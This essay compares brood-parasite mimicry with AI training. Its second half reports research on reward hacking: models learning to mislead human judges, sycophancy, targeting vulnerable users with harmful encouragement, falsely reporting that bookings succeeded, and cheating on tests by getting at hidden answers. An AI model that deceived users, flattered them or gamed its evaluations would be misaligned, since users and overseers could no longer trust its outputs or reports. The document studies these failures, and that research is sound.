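The gap also matters to a parasite that lays the wrong type of egg. If the host accepts only its own type, moving a tenth of the way towards that type brings the parasite no extra success. It has to cross most of the gap at once, which a mutation with a large effect might achieve but a series of small improvements would not. After that, a closer match again brings no benefit. Hosts with distinct egg types could therefore face parasites that copy whole types well but do not refine them further.

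### The receiver's two mistakes

Receivers could force exploiters to become more precise by rejecting anything slightly unusual, but stricter hosts also tend to throw out more of their own eggs. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. Because a host's own eggs and parasitic eggs overlap in appearance, the host makes some mistakes wherever it sets its acceptance threshold (the largest difference it will tolerate).

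The biologist Kern Reeve worked out in 1989 that the best setting for this threshold depends on how often the animal meets each kind of object and how much each mistake harms it. The threshold should be strict if parasites are common and do great damage, but if they are rare, a strict host will mostly harm itself.

Nick Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik applied this reasoning to reed warblers in 1996. They argued that whether a warbler should reject a cuckoo egg that resembles its own depends on how often it makes recognition errors and how likely its nest is to contain a cuckoo egg. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* notes that reed warblers may have particular difficulty because the eggs within one clutch vary.

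A simplified version shows how the two risks balance. A warbler lays four eggs. A cuckoo removes one of them when it lays its own, and the cuckoo chick destroys the other three. Let q be the probability that a cuckoo has laid in the nest, r the probability that the warbler then removes the cuckoo's egg, and e the probability that it throws out one of its own eggs from a nest with no cuckoo egg. A warbler that tries to reject cuckoo eggs saves three eggs with probability qr and loses one with probability (1 − q)e. It does better than a warbler that accepts everything if

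3qr > (1 − q)e, or equivalently q > e/(e + 3r).

If the cuckoo's egg is a crude imitation, the warbler might detect it 90% of the time and make a mistake in only 2% of unparasitised nests. Trying to reject then pays whenever cuckoos use more than about 0.7% of nests. If the egg is a close imitation, the warbler might detect it only 30% of the time and make a mistake in 10% of unparasitised nests. Trying to reject then pays only when cuckoos use more than 10% of nests.

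A better imitation can thus remove the selection that produced it. If cuckoos use 5% of nests, warblers in this example should reject crude eggs but accept close imitations. Once warblers accept every egg, cuckoos gain nothing from improving the imitation further. This may not last, because cuckoos may become more common when their eggs always survive, which would make rejection worthwhile again.

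### Do animals set their thresholds this way?

Many animals adjust their thresholds roughly as Reeve predicted. Honeybees guarding a hive accept more bees from other colonies when nectar is plentiful and robbery does less harm. Brown-and-yellow marshbirds reject good imitations of their eggs more often when their nests also contain poor imitations. Great reed warblers typically accept an egg that differs only slightly from their own, but are more likely to reject it if they have recently found an obviously foreign egg. One parasite's poorly matched egg can therefore make a host more likely to reject a better match laid by another.

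*The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 361 papers that cited Reeve's work. Only 45 had derived a prediction directly from his models. About 80% of these found what they predicted, 11% found it in part and 9% did not. Reeve is one of the review's authors, and researchers may be less likely to publish failed predictions, so the true success rate could be lower. The tests concentrated on animals that guard something and decide whom to admit. None tested Reeve's model of a male that searches repeatedly for mates, which is the situation of a male wasp near an orchid.

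A threshold model predicts that one European paper wasp should be stricter where a related parasitic species invades its nests, but Scharf and colleagues describe a study in which parasitised wasps accepted more intruders and also rejected more of their own nestmates. A change of threshold alone would have increased one error and reduced the other. The parasite may have interfered with the wasps' ability to tell nestmates from intruders, which would let it succeed without resembling its hosts more closely.

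Evidence about danger cues is also mixed. In several experiments, hosts rejected more eggs after seeing a parasite near the nest, often a stuffed one placed by researchers. But *Egg mimicry not the sight of a common cuckoo is the cue* reports that in video recordings of 70 great reed warbler nests, hosts that saw a real cuckoo were no more likely to reject its egg. They responded to how well the egg's background colour matched that of their own eggs. Cuckoos often visit nests without laying, so seeing one may not be a reliable cue.

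### Acceptance without deception

A host that keeps a foreign egg may have noticed it. *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species* describes a host that grasps eggs in its bill to remove them. These birds left the experimental egg in place in nearly 18% of the nests where they touched it. In 55% of cases, rufous-tailed scrub robins pecked at the experimental egg but did not remove it, although they could easily have done so. A researcher who counts every accepted egg as a successful deception will overestimate how well the imitation works.

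Parasites can also gain acceptance by making rejection more harmful. Great spotted cuckoos destroy the clutches of magpies that have removed a cuckoo egg, and Ruiz-Raya and Soler report that these magpies accept more cuckoo eggs in later nesting attempts. Brown-headed cowbirds seem to affect prothonotary warblers in a similar way. The punishment raises the parasite's success however much its egg differs from the host's, but most for eggs that hosts would otherwise have rejected. It therefore weakens selection for eggs that resemble the host's, as an undiscriminating host would.

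### A contest between three parties

In Reeve's original models, the animal adjusts its threshold while the things it has to tell apart stay the same. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, let the receiver, the original and the exploiter all evolve. Each puts some effort into influencing recognition. For the receiver that might mean sharper senses, for the original a more distinctive appearance, and for the exploiter a closer likeness. If these efforts are e_R, e_O and e_X, the probability that the receiver chooses the original over the exploiter is

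p = (c + e_O + e_R)/(c + e_O + e_R + e_X),

where c is a small constant. Let G_O be what the original gains if the receiver recognises it, and G_X what the exploiter gains if the receiver makes a mistake. When all three parties put in some effort, the stable result is

p = G_O/(G_O + G_X).

If the exploiter has three times as much to gain as the original, the receiver chooses correctly in only a quarter of contests.

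The receiver's own stake does not affect this result. A receiver with more at stake puts in more effort, but the original then reduces its own effort by the same amount, so accuracy does not change. Errors can therefore remain stable even when they greatly harm the receiver. The exploiter's effort also depends on the original's stake, and is greatest when the two have about as much to gain as each other. If G_X is 3, the exploiter's effort is 0.56 when G_O is 1, rises to 0.75 when G_O is 3, and falls back to 0.56 when G_O is 9.

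The result holds only if the original can change its effort independently of the receiver. A cowbird's nestmates may be able to do this, because a host chick that makes itself easier to recognise may get more food. An egg cannot, because its appearance comes from the mother that has to recognise it, and warbler chicks cannot once a cuckoo has pushed them out of the nest. In these cases the original does nothing to offset the receiver's extra effort, so the receiver's stake matters again. The model is also hard to test with numbers, because it measures each party's gain relative to the difficulty of making an effort, and nobody has measured that difficulty for a cuckoo or a warbler.

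### Letting signals and receivers evolve together

Computer simulations can follow such contests over many generations. In one that David Krakauer and Rufus Johnstone published in 1995, artificial neural networks acted as both senders and receivers of signals. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, honest signalling and exploitation persisted together. Because producing signals carried a penalty, receivers could get some honest information from them, but senders could still gain for a while by exploiting receivers' biases.

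Each bias disappeared soon after senders began to exploit it, because receivers evolved to stop responding. But new biases kept appearing through selection and chance, so exploitation never ended. When signals were free to produce, honesty collapsed and receivers evolved to ignore them. Exploitation then declined too, because senders could exploit receivers only while most signals were worth attending to.

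The simulation suggests that an exploiter has little time to refine an imitation if receivers can abandon a cue quickly. Exploits of cues that receivers cannot do without, such as floral scents for bees, could last much longer than the biases in the simulation.

Researchers can study camouflage in a similar way, because a camouflaged animal imitates its background. The predator is the receiver, and its error is to overlook the prey. In a 2002 experiment, Alan Bond and Alan Kamil let blue jays hunt digital moths on a screen. A program produced each new generation of moths with small random changes, and moths that the jays had found were much less likely to reproduce. Over the generations, the moths became harder to detect. They also became more varied than moths in control populations, because the jays were good at finding common patterns but often missed unusual ones.

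Variation had the opposite effect in drongos and cuckoos, where it protected the receivers. In both cases, being unpredictable helped whichever party the other was trying to recognise or copy. The jays could learn but did not evolve during the experiment, so the moths faced a receiver whose eyesight had a fixed upper limit.

Craig Reynolds removed that limit in *Coevolution of Camouflage* (2023), a simulation in which coloured patterns evolve against photographs of natural scenes. The predators are neural networks that evolve too, and they also learn to find prey during their simulated lives. This can produce both good camouflage and predators that are good at seeing through it. The networks do not have a bird's visual system, so a real bird might easily see patterns that they miss.

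### Why most imitations stay imperfect

Lund and colleagues call an imitation perfect if it does not differ consistently from the original. They note that such imitations are rare, and biologists have several explanations for why.

One is relaxed selection, meaning that receivers already respond to the imitation about as well as they would to an exact copy. Predators leave the harmless scarlet kingsnake alone when they mistake it for the venomous coral snake. Scharf and colleagues describe a study by David Kikuchi and David Pfennig in which predators attacked rough imitations less often where coral snakes were common than where they were rare. A predator that often meets coral snakes does better to avoid anything similar, so a rough likeness is enough to protect the kingsnake.

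In 2012, Heather Penney and colleagues reported that larger hoverfly species resembled bees and wasps more closely than smaller ones. Birds get more food from a large fly, so they have more reason to check it carefully. The finding is consistent with weaker selection for close mimicry in smaller species, although body size may affect resemblance for other reasons.

An exploiter with several kinds of receiver may have to compromise. Suppose a parasite lays equally often in the nests of two host species that both follow the acceptance rule above, and the hosts' eggs are three units apart. An egg halfway between them is 1.5 units from each and is accepted 73% of the time. An exact copy of one host's egg does worse, because it is accepted in 98% of that host's nests but only 12% of the other's, an average of 55%. If the hosts' eggs are six units apart, the halfway egg is accepted only 12% of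 the time, while an exact copy of one host's egg averages 49%.

This could help explain why cuckoos that use two similar reed warblers lay eggs that vary continuously, while cuckoos that use parrotbills and buntings lay distinct blue and whitish eggs. A female that also lays only in the right host's nests can raise her success from 49% to 98%, so large differences between hosts favour specialisation.

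A third possibility is that better imitations would succeed but the exploiter cannot produce them, because the necessary mutations have not occurred or its genes cannot combine in the right way. Cuckoo finches may be limited in this way because they inherit egg colour through the mother. Such a limit is hard to distinguish from a lack of time, since an exploiter that began recently would also produce imperfect imitations.

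Finally, receivers may prefer a signal that differs from the original. Male *Colletes* bees preferred an orchid's scent to that of local females, and a cuckoo chick that called only as fast as a warbler brood might get too little food. In these cases an exact copy would do worse than the imperfect one, so selection maintains the difference.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving receivers both the existing imitation and an exact copy of the original.

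| Explanation | How the exact copy should do | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed selection | About as well as the existing imitation | Closer likeness where receivers are stricter |
| Several receivers | Better with one receiver, worse with another | Closer likeness in exploiters with fewer kinds of receiver |
| Genetic limits or lack of time | Better with every receiver | Missing genetic variation, or closer likeness in older relationships |
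| Preference for exaggeration | Worse than the existing imitation | Strongest response at some distance from the original |

Experiments that put one host's egg in another's nest come close to this test. Cuckoo finch eggs are imperfect copies of tawny-flanked prinia eggs, but when Dixit and colleagues replaced them with other prinias' eggs in their model of rejection, the estimated acceptance rate hardly changed, which suggests relaxed selection.

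But that model included the colour of eggs and the extent and spread of their markings, not the complexity of those markings. Cuckoo finch eggs are known to have less complex markings than host eggs, and complexity has a small effect on rejection. A genetic limit on complexity could therefore still reduce the cuckoo finch's success. More complexity would not always help a host, however. In their earlier work on Weber's law, Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that the most recognisable eggs among common cuckoo hosts had moderately complex markings.

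### The five cases compared

The table gives measured values for one well-studied example of each case. A dash means that the experiments described so far supply no figure. The success rates count different events, so they can't be used to rank the exploits. For example, a wasp loses little by trying to copulate with a flower, but a warbler that raises a cuckoo loses its brood.

| Case | Who gains | Does each side adapt? | Fidelity | Specificity | Success rate |
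|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and flying insects | Nobody | Lamp: no. Insects: possibly, in city moths | — | Ten orders of insects at lamps in Costa Rica | Unusual flight in 123 of 125 recordings close to a lamp; 4% of moths released 85 metres away flew to one |
| Dummy egg and gulls | Nobody gains from the error | Dummy: only if an experimenter changes it. Gulls: — | — | — | — |
| African cuckoo egg and drongos | Cuckoo | Both | Average eggs differ by 0.12 JND in hue and 0.56 JND in luminance | One host species | 6.3% of eggs accepted (estimate from a model) |
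| Common cuckoo chick and reed warblers | Cuckoo | Cuckoo: yes. Warblers: no clear evidence of chick recognition | 5.6 calls a second, compared with 3.6 for a warbler brood; no JND value | — | About 85% of chicks not deserted |
| Tongue orchid and orchid dupe wasps | Orchid | Orchid: yes. Wasps: no clear evidence | — | One pollinator species | A third of wasps that landed tried to copulate with the first flower |

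Only the cuckoo's egg has had its fidelity measured in units of what the receiver can perceive. Getting a comparable figure for an orchid would require offering male wasps a graded series of scents, from the orchid's to the female's, and finding the smallest change that affects their behaviour. The same experiment would show whether an orchid would attract more wasps if its scent were slightly closer to the female's.

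## How precisely AI training exploits errors in its reward signal

Cuckoo eggs come to match host eggs because hosts keep some cuckoo eggs and throw out others. Training a language model, an AI system that produces text, also favours whatever passes a check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models with a method called reinforcement learning. Engineers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, score each response, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

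The score can come from an automatic test, such as whether a program produces the right output, or from users who click a thumbs-up button. Often it comes from a reward model. To build one, developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a second network to predict their choices. When the score is based on human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

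Training adjusts the probability of a response based only on its score, so a poor response that scores well by mistake becomes more common, just as a good one does. In an invented example, good responses score 1 and poor ones score 0. But one response in a thousand is a poor one that the reward model mistakenly scores 1.5. Each update multiplies the probability of each response by e raised to the power of its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

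| Updates | Good responses | Poor responses | Overrated responses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 64% | 35% | 1% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 92% | 2% | 6% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 57% | 0% | 43% | 1.21 |
| 15 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 1.45 |

A developer who read a few hundred responses at the start of training would probably not see the error. For the first five updates, training mostly replaces poor responses with good ones. After that, the score can rise much further only if overrated responses replace the good ones, so quality collapses while the average score keeps rising.

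### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so hard that the true goal suffers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people and called its scores "gold". They used those scores to label the better response in each pair, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels as proxies. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

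They compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, in which the language model stays the same but writes n responses and the proxy picks one. To measure how far each method had shifted the outputs, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

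best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is zero before optimisation, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

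Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. Picking the best of 10 responses raises the gold score by 0.83, and picking the best of 148 raises it by 1.00, the maximum possible with this proxy. Picking the best of 60,000 raises it by only 0.66, although the winning response has the highest proxy score of the three. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit the results when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

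Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their errors did less damage. The researchers compared only two sizes of language model and were surprised that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Regressional Goodhart, caused by simple noise in the proxy, would make quality rise less than the proxy score but would not make it fall. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because they considered their language models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

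The gold score was a network's output, so the experiment measures only how one reward model differs from another. It leaves out cases where human judges choose a response that does not give them what they want.

The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and used GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these results too.

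Developers can also collect fresh judgements and retrain the reward model as the outputs change. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds of retraining should add βd ln k to the final gold score, if α and β stay constant. Going from eight rounds to sixteen would therefore help only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

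The rise and fall also appears with newer kinds of score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, with rewards based on rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer), and checked it against a separate medical test. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the separate test score peaked at 31.2%. That score was lower by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72% and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. A model trained on science questions fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

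### Which errors training finds

Reward models make some kinds of mistake far more often than others. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open-source reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one that exploited a known type of weakness. On average, the models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. But in one category, "hedge stripping", one model chose the good response only 21% of the time and another 40%, both worse than guessing.

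The largest of the eight open-source models did worse than several smaller ones on most types of weakness. This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, who varied size while keeping the design and training data the same. The eight models come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

An error also does no harm unless the optimisation method can exploit it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this using a mathematical example with only a few possible outputs. In one version, the score overrates poor outputs that are rare at first. A flexible method, which could change the probability of every output, raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, but stronger optimisation then reduced it to 0.40. A restricted method could not change the probabilities enough to exploit the rare outputs fully, and the true reward ended at 0.60.

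In the other version, the score overrates an output that is already common. The restricted method could exploit this error easily, and the true reward fell to 0.04 while the score rose to 0.87. Limiting how far training can move a model may therefore protect against errors in scoring unusual outputs but not common ones.

### Images evolved to fool a classifier

An exploit can fit a scorer's errors closely without resembling the real object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred images to fool classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture. A program changed images at random and kept any version that raised the classifier's confidence that the image showed, say, a lion.

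The first target was a network that recognised handwritten digits. Within 50 generations, every run had produced images that the network classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence, though people saw only static. The second target, AlexNet, was harder to fool. It had been trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. When the program altered individual pixels, the median confidence after 20,000 generations was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99% or more.

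The researchers then let the program alter a small pattern-drawing network instead of individual pixels. This made symmetrical and repetitive images easy to produce, and the classifier's median confidence reached 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. The classifier had the same errors as before, but the search could now reach more of them.

Many of these images contained a fragment of the right object. The image that AlexNet classified as a baseball had red stitching on a white background, but no ball. Some images repeated the same fragment many times, and removing the extra copies slightly lowered the classifier's confidence. Selection required only the features that distinguish a class from the others, so nothing favoured a complete picture.

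Some images also fooled a second network that had played no part in the search, while others fooled only the network that had guided it. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit network to put the fooling images in a class of their own, the program bred new images that fooled the retrained network, and this continued through many rounds of retraining.

### Wrong answers that people accept

A developer who looked at the fooling images would see at once that they were static, not digits. But training on human judgement could produce errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with 35 people who judged answers about long passages of text and 10 students who judged computer programs.

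In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one specific to this task and one based on general human preferences. The judges could read the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, each program's training score depended only on whether it passed the two simplest available tests. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Each group judged the model's responses to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

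| Task and training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong responses accepted before training | Wrong responses accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the responses were correct. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to a change in which questions it failed. The judges had not become careless either. The students spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the trained model, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests.

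Some of the incorrect programs passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, although training had never used those tests. People tend to check programs with a few simple inputs, much as training did, so a program that exploited the training check often passed the student's tests too. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, which made the students rely more on their tests.

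However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that much of the reading experiment's result may come from mistakes in the training code. A longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, explains that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the language model, which in most cases removed the part that answered the question. The reward models did not see the passage at all.

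So neither network could identify the right answer, and the language model could raise its score only by producing more persuasive arguments. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then supplied the full passages, used a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, correctness now rose along with the score. When they went back to the cut passages, correctness was lower, but it still did not fall during training as the score rose. So the cuts cannot explain the whole difference, and the newer model or the reasoning step must also have helped.

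Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that withholding the passage simulates judges who have no time to read it. The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose instructions the code had cut short in roughly 30% of cases. The original study still shows that people accepted more wrong responses from these models after training, but it gives little indication of how often this happens when the model and its scorer have the information they need.

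### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI met a related problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the language model ChatGPT then used, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

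The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the clicks contributed.

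OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it counted thumbs-up clicks and users' preferences, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to pass. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial liked it.

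The second check therefore had the same weakness as the first. Gao and colleagues could detect overoptimisation because their gold score did not reward everything the proxy rewarded by mistake. If a developer's final test has the same errors as the training score, both will rise even while quality falls.

### Treating a vulnerable minority differently

The sycophantic GPT-4o pleased users in general, but a language model can also learn to exploit only the users who reward it for harmful behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback produced by other language models.

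In the simulated conversations, users asked for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice about trying something harmful, or an opinion on politics. At first the researchers made every user exploitable in some way. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Those users could not see that the booking had failed, so they rewarded the model for saying it had succeeded.

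In a second experiment, on the conversations about personal problems, only a minority of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when these vulnerable users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give the others appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions no longer said that users were gullible.

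An invented example shows why training favours distinguishing vulnerable users from others. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises approval from 50% to 90% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable, but lowers it from 80% to 20% among everyone else. A model that encouraged everyone would lose 58 percentage points of average approval, while one that encouraged only the vulnerable users would gain 0.8 points. The gain is small, but nothing in the reward offsets it, because other users' approval stays the same.

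The same arithmetic makes the behaviour hard to detect with averages. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the models that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the untrained model. Those tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

Two remedies worked only partly. The researchers mixed in data from ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them. This also avoided bad feedback, and the filter was less likely to catch it.

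The experiment shows that such targeting is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. The researchers designed the users' reactions and acknowledge that some were unrealistic. But similar training also made larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behave harmfully.

A model can target a group only if something in the conversation identifies that group. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually know nothing about the paid annotators who judge their responses. Training on annotators' feedback should therefore favour exploits that work on the average annotator. Users, however, reveal a great deal about themselves in what they write.

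### A program trained against one opponent

The users in that experiment were part of a mixed population. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to exploit a single opponent at the board game Go. The opponent was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would respond. It was rewarded for winning the game, and that reward contained no error. The errors it exploited were in KataGo's evaluation of the board.

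A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The researchers then blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while it could still affect the result, and trained the adversary again. The new adversary learned to exploit a different weakness, in which KataGo lets its opponent surround and capture a large ring of its stones. It won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo playing without search.

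Looking ahead helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which the researchers estimated made it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 95.7% of games. Against a version without the patch that examined 10 million positions before each move, the adversary won 72%. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

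Even amateurs beat the adversary at Go. It had learned what makes KataGo blunder, which is of little use against a person who does not make the same mistake. But the exploit also worked on other very strong Go programs that the adversary had never played, and human experts learned to use it against them, so these programs probably share the weakness.

KataGo's developer later trained it on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that, after one of these updates, researchers trained an existing adversary further and it succeeded again with a larger, oblong ring. The adversary won 56% of games against the updated KataGo, which examined 65,536 positions before each move. The first ring attack won more often, so the defence seems to have made the exploit harder, but it did not remove it.

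### Cheating on tests

Recent language models that can use tools and write and run programs sometimes pass an automatic test of their work without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining all such behaviour in one rate, because exploiting a learned reward model is different from exploiting a visible test or tampering with the program that runs the test.

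Reward hacking can make it impossible to measure how capable a model is. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. For example, the model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

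| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | — |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The higher figures are far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

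Exploit rates on other tests vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 13.9% of attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Zero and in none by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. *EvalSafetyGap* compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. The comparison suggests that such training can increase reward hacking, but it covers only one family of models.

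A model that rarely exploits errors in one test may exploit them often in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of loophole in 21 text games and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Like the programs that bred fooling images, these models exploit the errors they can find. Even within a single type, some loopholes were easier to find than others, and models exploited them at very different rates.

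*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for deliberate exploits on five sets of tasks, most of them in programming. The rate of exploits generally rose with each new model release, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers treat these figures as descriptive, because the rate also depends on how many loopholes each task offers and they did not test every model under the same conditions.

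The fall may be due to better training or to exploits that are harder to notice. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to detect. It added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less visibly, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

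## Where the comparison with AI training holds and where it fails

Cuckoo eggs can become close forgeries without any cuckoo intending it, and AI training may work in a similar way. The model's responses correspond to the eggs, and the evaluator that scores them, which may be a reward model, an automatic test or a person, corresponds to the host. If the comparison holds, training could produce responses that exploit an evaluator's errors as precisely as cuckoo eggs exploit a warbler's.

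A different comparison is with a street lamp, which gains nothing from the insects that crash around it. On this reading, a reward model fails when training pushes responses outside the range of examples that developers fitted it to. The failure doesn't become more precise, because nothing benefits from it.

### The argument for the cuckoo

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, puts the cuckoo argument in engineering terms. It uses "main system" for the AI that developers want to build and "helper" for any AI that helps to train or check it. When a helper's score is the training signal, as in RLHF, the main system is trained partly to exploit the helper. The "adversary" may then be a fairly stupid optimisation process, such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps.

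The essay rates several training methods by how likely the main system is to exploit its helper, though these ratings are only the researchers' judgement. It rates reinforcement learning from a learned reward model as high risk. It rates imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples, as low to medium risk because the model gains nothing by scoring well with a helper. The risk also depends on whether the main system has only rough information about how the helper works, can query it, or has its code and weights.

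A cuckoo lineage gets very little information from each egg, because the host either accepts or rejects it. A reward model returns a number for every response, so training can favour a response that scores 0.71 over one that scores 0.70. An exploit becomes more precise only where slightly better versions do better, so training against a reward model should often refine exploits more steadily than cuckoos refine their eggs. Training against a test that returns only pass or fail lacks this advantage.

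### Where the feedback goes

We can choose between the two readings by asking whether the evaluator's mistakes change what it evaluates. A lamp stays the same however many insects crash into it, but cuckoo egg colours that hosts accept become more common. Reinforcement learning is like the cuckoo case in this respect, because it makes overrated responses more probable.

Best-of-n sampling has no counterpart to the brood parasite, because the language model stays the same and its next n responses are no better at exploiting the reward model's errors. It is more like a gull choosing the largest of several dummy eggs. Gao and colleagues found that quality rose and then fell with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, so a fall in quality is not in itself evidence of an exploiter.

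Reinforcement learning also differs from the cuckoo in an important way. A warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg has always made a mistake, but a reward model that gives a high score may be right. Let a response's score be S = G + E, where G is its real quality and E is the evaluator's error. If each update multiplies a response's probability by e^(ηS), where η is small, and then rescales the probabilities, average quality changes by approximately

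η Cov(G, S) = η [Var(G) + Cov(G, E)].

Here Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance. All cuckoo eggs are about equally bad for a warbler, so G hardly varies among them, and both terms in the brackets are close to zero. Selection can then act only on E, how acceptable the egg looks.

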